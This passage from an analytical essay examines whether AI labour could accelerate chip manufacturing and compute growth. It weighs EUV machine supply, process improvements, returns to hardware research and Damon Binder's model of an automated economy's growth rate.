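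Even 4 gigawatts would be valuable while logic wafers are scarce, but the 7 nm fabs already have other customers. The new chips would also need HBM, which is even scarcer than logic wafers. The case for 7 nm would be stronger if EUV machines became the limit, since making logic wafers at 7 nm would leave more EUV time for memory.

### Improved manufacturing processes

A better process can put more transistors on each wafer or reduce the energy each transistor uses. AI labour could propose new materials and transistor shapes, simulate them and choose which experiments to run. Engineers would still have to test the results on real wafers. A new node takes TSMC five to seven years to develop, so most of the nodes that will be in use in 2030 are already well under way.

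Suppose each new node raises compute per wafer by 30% and arrives every two years. If AI shortened the interval to 18 months, annual growth in compute per wafer would rise from 14% to 19%. After five years, compute per wafer would be about 24% higher than without AI. This is a modest gain, and some of it would disappear if newer nodes needed more machine time. A node that gives 30% more compute per wafer but needs 20% more EUV passes yields only 8% more compute per EUV machine.

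Computational lithography is one part of process work that AI and faster computers can speed up directly. Engineers use it to calculate how to distort the pattern on a mask so that the wafer ends up with the right shape. Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys reported speed-ups of 40 to 60 times, which are their own figures for computing time. If these calculations take two weeks of a two-year project, making them 50 times as fast shortens the project by about 2%. The benefit could be larger if engineers used the saved time to try better masks, but showing that would require data on the yield or density of finished wafers.

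Memory may have more room for a large change. Makers plan to move to 3D DRAM, which stacks memory cells vertically in the chip, by the end of the decade or soon after. Patel expects this to greatly increase the number of bits each EUV pass can produce. But memory fabs would need a very different mix of deposition and etching machines, so AI could finish the design years before the industry could make the chips in volume.

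The evidence on how much longer transistors can shrink is mixed. According to *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, an industry roadmap that once forecast a half-pitch (half the spacing between repeated features) of 8 nm for 2028 now forecasts it for 2033. But the essay also reports that recent data show much stronger shrinking than its author had expected. It treats the delay as ambiguous, because engineers may have hit a barrier, or they may keep finding easier improvements that let them postpone the hard ones.

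### How much room is left?

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* makes a pessimistic forecast that performance will plateau between 2027 and 2035. Among 1,948 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, transistor size and the number of processing cores explained almost all the improvement in performance, and the forecast extrapolates both to their assumed limits. However, the model covers 32-bit arithmetic and leaves out 3D designs and the specialised units that do most AI calculations. Epoch AI also cites another estimate that 20 to 100 times as many transistors could fit in a given area, depending on how well engineers can stack them.

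Ho and colleagues instead estimate the least energy a conventional chip could use for a 4-bit operation. They add up the energy lost when transistors switch, when signals charge the wires between them and when current leaks. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023. This is very uncertain, since their range for transistor switching alone is 3.3 × 10¹⁴ to 1.1 × 10¹⁸, a factor of more than 3,000.

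*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) rounds this down to about 100× for conventional chips. About 100× would also be left in late 2026 if efficiency had kept doubling every 2.7 years since Ho and colleagues published. At that pace, another 100× would take 18 years, so research would have to go more than four times as fast to achieve it by the end of 2030.

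The 100× refers to calculations per joule, though, and the gain per wafer could be different. The energy needed to charge a wire is proportional to the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts the energy to a quarter. But transistors switch more slowly at lower voltages. If halving the voltage also halved the chip's speed, the chip would do four times as much computing per joule but half as much per wafer. A company might accept that if it were short of electricity, but not if it were short of wafers.

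### New kinds of hardware

Conventional chips are far from the physical limits on energy efficiency. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases a minimum amount of heat, which allows at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. Davidson and colleagues assume ten erasures per operation, so the limit is 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips manage about 10¹³, so their efficiency could in principle improve by a factor of roughly a million or more. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle exceed this limit.

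Nobody knows how to build a practical AI chip anywhere near that limit. The blog post *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* rates optical computing as the most promising alternative, because one beam of light can carry many signals at once. It rates superconducting and quantum computers, which need extreme cooling, as less promising, and predicts that reversible computing will be most useful in space, where energy is expensive.

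New machines for making conventional chips face similar delays. Several companies want to replace the light source in EUV machines with a particle accelerator, which could also produce shorter wavelengths for printing finer features. Patel thinks one of them could succeed, but that a design that is simple and easy to build in large numbers is very unlikely. ASML had EUV partly working in the early 2010s and took another five to seven years to get it into mass production.

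AI labour could search a huge number of possible materials and devices, including many that human researchers would never get to. The best candidates would still need prototypes, factories, suppliers and software. The safest assumption is no gain from this route by 2030. Over 20 years, it could matter more than the other three routes combined.

### What past research says about future returns

Davidson and colleagues, at the research organisation Forethought, estimate the returns to hardware research from its history instead of considering each route separately. They start from the estimate that each doubling of cumulative research inputs has produced about five doublings of computation per dollar. This figure comes from Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, which puts recent growth at about 25% a year for computation per dollar and about 5% a year for investment in hardware research.

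Davidson describes the numbers in that part of his report as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". The result is very sensitive to the growth rate of investment, because that rate is small. If the true figure were 8% instead of 5%, the result would fall from five to about three. Computation per dollar also differs from compute per wafer. It rises when chips get cheaper to make, even if compute per wafer stays the same, and it can grow more slowly than compute per wafer when wafers get more expensive.

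The returns matter because better chips can run more AI researchers, who can then design better chips. Progress accelerates only if the returns are above one, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles compute. If a doubling of research quadruples compute, there are four times as many AI researchers to do the next doubling, which needs twice as much research and so takes half as long. If it gives only half a doubling of compute, the next doubling of research takes 1.4 times as long.

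In Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), they adjust the historical five in several steps:

1. They assume that people's thinking accounts for 60% of research inputs, which reduces the returns from five to three.
2. They double the three to six, because more compute also allows companies to train more capable AI researchers.
3. They lower the six to about four, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first.

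They then reduce the estimate a little more to allow for the view of some experts that conventional chips are near their limits. They conclude that automated chip research has very roughly a 65% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, if regulation and other human obstacles don't slow it. In the second step, they count the value of better AI researchers as well as the amount of computation. Without that step, the same reductions give about two doublings of compute for each doubling of cognitive research, which is the better number for estimating compute alone.

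Even two may be too high, because in the past laboratories and equipment grew along with the number of researchers. Multiplying five by 60% corrects for this only if cognitive labour can keep replacing equipment at a steady rate, as in a Cobb–Douglas function. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, each additional AI researcher contributes less when the supply of test wafers and microscopes doesn't grow too.

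The table shows how much this matters if research initially adds 5% a year to the cumulative total, returns stay at their historical value of five, and abundant AI labour works for three years in laboratories that stay the same size.

| Research labour and σ | Speed of research | Computation per dollar after three years | Relative to trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past trend, with laboratories growing too | – | 2.1× | 1.0 |
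| 10× labour, σ = 0.5 | 2.2× | 4.1× | 2.0 |
| Unlimited labour, σ = 0.5 | 2.5× | 4.9× | 2.4 |
| 10× labour, σ = 1 | 4.0× | 10.4× | 5.0 |

If returns are a third lower because the easiest discoveries are gone, the values in the last column fall to 1.6, 1.8 and 2.9 for the three cases with AI. At σ = 0.5, unlimited labour adds only slightly more than a tenfold increase in labour, so acceleration would soon stop unless the laboratories also grew.

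The right value of σ probably differs between chip design and process research. Chip designers mostly need computers, which become more plentiful as chips improve, so acceleration is most plausible in design. Process researchers need wafers, machines and months of fab time. On either route, fabs must make the improved chips in large numbers before those chips can run many more AI researchers, and the table leaves out this delay. For the first three years of abundant AI research, a forecaster could reasonably assume that computation per dollar reaches 1.5 to 2.5 times its existing trend. That range already includes gains from both design and process research, so it replaces the separate estimates for those routes and should not be multiplied by them.

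## Comparing compute growth with growth of the economy

Robots that could build fabs could also build power stations, steelworks and more robots, so the rest of the economy might grow quickly too. If compute grew more slowly than everything else, it would become scarce and limit the number of robots and AI workers, whereas faster growth would make it cheap. Comparing the two growth rates requires an estimate of how fast an automated economy could grow.

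In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes that robots and AI can replace every worker but that production methods otherwise stay the same.

### Binder's model of an automated economy

Binder starts from the US government's 2017 input–output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. The entry for aluminium in aircraft manufacturing, for example, gives the dollars of aluminium that go into each dollar of aircraft. He combines the tables with official data on the equipment and buildings each industry holds and how fast they wear out. He then adds two industries, robots and data centres, which supply the labour.

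If nobody consumed anything, each industry's output would have only three uses:

**output = inputs used up + replacement of worn-out capital + growth rate × capital**

This has to hold for every product at once, because extra glass can't make up for a shortage of steel. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which all industries can grow together, which Binder calls the Von Neumann growth rate.

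Suppose an economy makes only machines and steel, and nothing wears out. Making $1 of machines a year takes 30 cents of steel and $1 of installed machines. Making $1 of steel a year takes 10 cents of steel and $2 of installed machines. For every $3 of new machines, the economy must make $1 of steel, with 90 cents going into the machines and 10 cents into making the steel. This takes $5 of installed machines in total, so adding $3 of new ones expands the stock by 60% a year. If steelmaking needed twice as many machines, the economy would need $7 of installed machines to make the same $3 of new ones, and growth would fall to 43%.

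The table shows Binder's growth rates for the real economy. Each row adds an assumption to the ones above it. "Emergency" means plants have staff around the clock but still stop for maintenance, and the last column assumes they never stop.

| Assumption added | Present hours | Emergency | All 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and compute | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
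| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays in building and delivery | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

These are continuous rates, so 0.59 a year means output grows by a factor of e^0.59, or 1.8, and doubles in 14 months. At 0.95, it grows 2.6-fold a year and doubles in about 9 months. Binder expects a fully automated economy to grow at a rate between those in the last two columns. The share of its output that people would consume is much less certain, since rival companies and countries might reinvest nearly everything to keep up with each other.

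The results describe the fastest growth that present methods allow, not a forecast. Fin Moorhouse interviewed Binder for the podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). The person who reposted the episode on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is.

### The slower start from today's economy

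Today's economy makes the wrong mix of goods to grow this fast. At the maximum growth rate, machinery would rise from 1.1% of American output to about 17%, and construction from under 5% to almost 20%. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the shift to this new mix, using 71 broader industries and keeping consumption at or above today's level.

Output of machinery and metals can double within months, because the economy makes little of them compared with what it would need. Electricity takes longest to double, because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. If the economy saves half its output and new capital takes six months to come into use, electricity output doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later.

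In a simpler version of the model, total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of GDP into a new automated sector, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1%. The delay is only seven years, even though the investment is 130 times smaller, because the new sector reinvests its own output. Similarly, ASML's small size would not be a lasting obstacle if it could grow at the rate in Binder's model. At that rate, 0.59 a year, it would go from making 65 EUV machines a year to 650 in under four years. But ASML and its suppliers may not be able to grow that fast.

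### Would advanced chips be the bottleneck?

A commenter on Binder's first post thought advanced chips might well be the main obstacle to doubling the economy's physical capital, and that doubling chip production every year with present technology would be difficult. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about cost, and that a larger chip sector can compensate for longer lead times. But he had not looked at chips in detail, and he conceded that his data might be hiding the problem by grouping chips into a broader sector.

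The commenter was not convinced. They thought the answer depends on whether much higher spending can make up for the difficulty of rapidly expanding such a complex industry, and that chips might become the bottleneck at the fourth doubling even if they were not at the first. But they also thought chips probably wouldn't prevent fairly fast growth overall.

Binder is right about the size of the investment. The 700 EUV machines that Patel expects by the end of 2030 would cost about $210 billion at $300 million each, or 0.6% of the $34 trillion of American capital in Binder's model. Even the highest estimate above for expanding 3 nm capacity sixfold, $460 billion, is only 1.4% of that capital.

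His figures also imply that AI workers would need surprisingly few chips. He uses the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second could match a human brain. At that rate, a server with eight current accelerators, running all year, does the work of about 130 people who each work about 2,000 hours. The server draws about 12 kilowatts, or 92 watts per worker replaced. Replacing a billion workers would then take 92 gigawatts of servers, slightly less than one year's output at the low end of the range estimated above for EUV machines in 2030.

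However, Carlsmith's plausible range covers a factor of 10,000. If each AI worker needed a hundred times as much compute as the central estimate, a billion of them would need 9,200 gigawatts, or 48 to 97 years of that output. Better chips and more efficient AI models would reduce this requirement, and Binder expects any shortage to be brief because the cost of running AI keeps falling. Even so, his conclusion depends much more on how much compute a worker needs than on the cost of a fab.

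Binder's results in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) show that the costs of robots and chips matter for growth. Raising both costs tenfold cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 at emergency utilisation, which lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18. Yet Binder later writes that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly. His table raises the two costs together, so it doesn't show how much of the slowdown comes from chips.

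Another commenter suggested that production of chips on older nodes would be easier to expand than production of chips that need EUV. That could matter if AI workers need as little compute as Binder assumes. If there were also enough memory, the world's 7 nm wafers could each year supply as much compute as 4–16 gigawatts of Rubin chips, enough for at least 40 million AI workers at 92 watts each.

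### Do the model's assumptions fit chipmaking?

The government publishes capital data for only about 70 broad sectors, so Binder gives each detailed industry the capital intensity of its parent sector. In the model, computer assemblers therefore have as much equipment per dollar of sales as chipmakers. In 2025, TSMC had NT$0.91 of property, plant and equipment for each NT$1 of sales, but NT$1.85 for each NT$1 of operating costs, because its chips sold for about twice what they cost to make. If competition lowered chip prices, the higher figure would be the better guide to capital intensity.

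The tables also describe American industry in 2017, and the model assumes no foreign trade. The data therefore contain little about TSMC and ASML, the companies most likely to limit the supply of advanced chips.

Broad categories can lower the estimated growth rate as well as raise it. When Binder used international tables with only 45 sectors, the American rate fell from 0.61 to 0.54, because with more detailed data the model can expand the parts of each sector that reproduce fastest. But if every robot needs chips, the economy can't avoid a slow-growing chip industry by favouring other kinds of electronics.

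#### Long delays

Binder assumes that equipment takes one month on average to come into use and that buildings take six. In a fast-growing economy, a delay is expensive because the same resources could have been multiplying elsewhere. If capital is idle for some time before it produces anything, its effective cost rises by this factor:

**cost factor = e^(growth rate × delay in years)**

| Delay | At 0.59 a year | At 0.95 a year |
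|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| 9 months | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 18 months | 2.42 | 4.16 |
| 24 months | 3.25 | 6.69 |

At the lower growth rate, a one-month wait raises the cost by only 5%, but an 18-month wait, the short end of the usual range for chipmaking equipment, multiplies it by 2.4.

That probably overstates the cost. A customer may spend much of the 18 months in a queue before the toolmaker uses any materials for the order. Even during assembly, workers add many of the parts near the end. For this reason, Binder counts only half the construction time of buildings as a delay. If an EUV machine took 18 months to build in this way, the average delay would be nine months and the factor would be 1.56. The months of reassembly at the customer's site still count in full, because the whole machine has already been built but can't yet be used.

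Even the larger factor would slow growth only slightly in the earlier economy of machines and steel. Suppose each dollar of machines needs one cent of chips, and chipmaking takes $3 of installed machines for each dollar of annual output. Growth then falls from 60% to 58.9% a year. If delays multiply the chipmakers' capital costs by 2.4, it falls to 57.5%. Binder's reply is correct on these assumptions, because the economy devotes only a little more of its output to chips.

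But suppose chip production can't grow faster than 24% a year, however much anyone spends. If each machine still needs the same amount of chips, the whole economy can grow by at most 24% a year, even though chips cost almost nothing compared with everything else. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether more spending can produce more chips quickly enough.

Binder argues that a few skills AI lacks would not stop growth. If people must still do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because workers freed from the other 19 tasks could move to that one. The argument is weaker for a task like polishing EUV mirrors, which takes long training and special machines.

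#### Hours of operation

The growth rate Binder calculates rises from 0.45 to 0.95 if plants run all 168 hours of the week instead of their present hours. He takes the present hours for manufacturing from a Census Bureau survey of plants. For construction, he uses 40 hours a week, so working around the clock would more than quadruple the hours.

A leading fab has little to gain from longer hours, because it already runs around the clock and its EUV machines are up about 90% of the time. So Binder's present-hours column is a better guide than the other two for equipment inside fabs.

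Companies further up the supply chain may have more to gain. If a supplier tests parts for 80 hours a week, robots working through the night could double its output without new test machines. Longer hours would also help construction crews, especially in the United States.

### How fast is compute growing now?

AI compute is already growing about as fast as the upper end of Binder's range. The table converts the main figures into the same units. The EUV rows use the 24% growth expected for 2026 in the number of machines, and the combined row adds improvements in chips' energy efficiency, which have been running at 29% a year.

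| Quantity | Growth in a year | Continuous rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute installed worldwide, 2025 | 3.0× | 1.10 | 8 months |
| Automated economy, all 168 hours | 2.6× | 0.95 | 9 months |
| New AI compute per year, since 2024 | 2.5× | 0.92 | 9 months |
| Automated economy, emergency | 1.8× | 0.59 | 14 months |
| EUV machines and better chips combined | 1.6× | 0.47 | 18 months |
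| Automated economy with consumption, emergency | 1.4× | 0.32 | 26 months |
| EUV machines alone | 1.24× | 0.22 | 39 months |

The first and third rows are Epoch AI's estimates. More machines and more efficient chips together account for growth of only about 1.6× a year, which leaves a further factor of nearly 1.6 to explain. Some of it comes from wafers shifting from phones and PCs to AI, a one-off gain. The rest presumably comes from designs that improved faster than the long-run trend and from getting more out of existing fabs. This split is rough because energy efficiency is not the same as compute per wafer.

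The compute used in the largest AI training runs has grown faster still. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* put its growth at about 4× a year and considered chip manufacturing as one of four possible limits. But a developer can enlarge a training run by using more of the chips it already has or by running them for longer, so this figure is a poor measure of growth in the supply of compute.

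### Would compute outgrow the economy?

Compute would probably grow faster than the economy for the first few years, because the chip industry is already expanding while the economy would still be shifting towards machinery and metals. The table compares electricity, Binder's best single measure of the size of the economy, with compute under two simple assumptions. Neither assumption includes help from AI labour or further wafers taken from other products.

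| | After 4.3 years | After 6.6 years |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity in an automated economy | 2× | 4× |
| Compute, if only the number of EUV machines grows | 2.5× | 4.1× |
| Compute, if chips also improve by 29% a year | 7.5× | 22× |

If chips keep improving, compute builds up a large lead over the economy. Even if the economy then reinvested all its output and grew at 0.59 a year, it would take another 14 years to catch up with compute growing at 0.47 a year. If the economy reinvested only half its output, Binder calculates that it would double every 20 months. That is slightly slower than compute, so the economy would never catch up. If chips stopped improving, the economy would overtake compute after about seven years.

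The main reason to expect less compute is that chipmaking depends so heavily on ASML, as the Samsung engineer argues in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*. By contrast, an ordinary steelmaker can buy equipment from several suppliers and hire workers from its rivals.

*Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, by Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, concludes that a lack of skilled people makes it unlikely that chip factories could supply more than 10³⁶ operations in total by 2034. That limit is extremely loose, since even 1,000 gigawatts of H100s, at 1.4 kilowatts each, would take about 45,000 years to perform that many 16-bit operations. If skilled people are indeed the main obstacle, abundant AI labour that can do their cognitive work should help more than it would if chipmaking machines were the main obstacle, at least until those machines become scarce.

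The strongest reason to expect more compute is that customers can afford to spend heavily on a small part of the supply chain. According to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, if data-centre companies paid $200 billion instead of $100 billion for 100 gigawatts of generating equipment, the extra money would cover about 20 years of the turbine makers' total capital spending. Power accounts for only about 7% of a data centre's cost, so the higher price could be worth paying for faster delivery. The same argument applies more strongly to EUV machines, which are an even smaller part of the cost.

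But paying more can't open ASML's second campus before 2029, and rival turbine designs are much easier to find than rival EUV machines. Extra money will therefore probably have more effect after 2029 than before, provided ASML and its suppliers receive it soon enough to start building.

Household consumption also slows economic growth more than it slows compute growth. A whole country can't easily reinvest everything it makes, because people need food and housing. An industry that uses about 1% of the country's capital can keep expanding rapidly while everyone else consumes as usual.

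### More compute and more AI labour

Part of any new compute can run AI workers that help make more chips. Davidson and colleagues call this the chip production feedback loop. Its strength depends on what the additional labour can do.

If a fab's equipment is fixed, adding labour soon has little effect on output. With a capital share of 0.8 and an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) of 0.5, three successive doublings of labour raise output by only 11%, 6% and 3%.

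Chipmaking's cognitive work would also need very little of the world's compute. On Binder's figures, a thousand servers drawing 12 megawatts could do the work of 130,000 people. If AI workers needed so little compute, the industry would have all the ordinary engineering labour it could use long before compute doubled. More compute would help mainly if it led to more capable AI or chip companies used it for much larger simulations.

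Robots and new machines make the loop much stronger. If chipmakers and toolmakers double their labour, buildings and machines together, they can double their output, and the new output can pay for the next doubling. That gives steady exponential growth. For growth to accelerate, each doubling must make the next one easier. Suppose doubling the industry reduces the capital needed for each chip by 10%, because larger factories are more efficient and engineers learn from experience. If the first doubling took 14 months, the second would take 12.6 months and the third 11.3.

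Davidson and colleagues put the chance that chip production could sustain acceleration by itself at about 80%, compared with about 65% for chip research. The higher figure is reasonable in the long run, because building more copies of a factory doesn't get harder the way making new discoveries does. But they present the analysis as a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

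The 80% probability also doesn't cover how soon acceleration would start or how fast growth would be. An industry whose doubling time fell from four years to three and a half would be accelerating, but it would still be growing more slowly than EUV machines were in 2026. Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to start later than the rapid improvement of AI itself and to proceed more slowly. Forecasts for the first few years should therefore give more weight to delivery times for machines than to the probability of eventual acceleration.

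### Compute supply in published forecasts

Forecasters often simplify the supply of compute because their main interest is AI research or the wider economy. Tom Davidson's compute-centric model, in his *Takeoff speeds report*, multiplies spending on compute by the computation each dollar buys. In the model, AI can speed up the hardware research that makes compute cheaper, and companies can spend more as AI becomes more valuable. The model includes the feedback from better chips, but in reality higher spending might only raise the price of scarce wafers.

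Epoch AI's GATE, a 2025 model of AI automation and economic growth, treats compute as a type of capital. Investors choose how much of the economy's output to spend on it, and better hardware gives them more computation for their money. GATE is therefore useful for studying how the value of AI might attract investment. Like Davidson's model, it has no separate stock of EUV machines that could run short.

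The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released a model at the end of 2025 that takes the future growth of compute as an input. In the model, AI speeds up software research but not chip production. This simplification is sensible for a forecast of the next year or two, when new machines could add little, but over a decade it leaves out the chip production loop.

A forecaster can test any of these models by converting its compute into gigawatts and then into machines. Suppose the world adds 20 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026 and the compute added each year keeps growing 2.5×. The additions in 2030 would then provide 39 times as much compute as those in 2026. If chips become 29% more efficient each year, each gigawatt would provide 2.8 times as much compute, so the industry would have to add about 280 gigawatts in 2030. At Patel's 3.5 EUV machines per gigawatt, that would take nearly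 1,000 machines, even if they made only AI chips. Under ASML's present plans, the world would have about 755 at the end of 2030. Continuing the 2.5× trend to 2030 would therefore require faster machines, more machines, or chips that improve faster than they have in the past.
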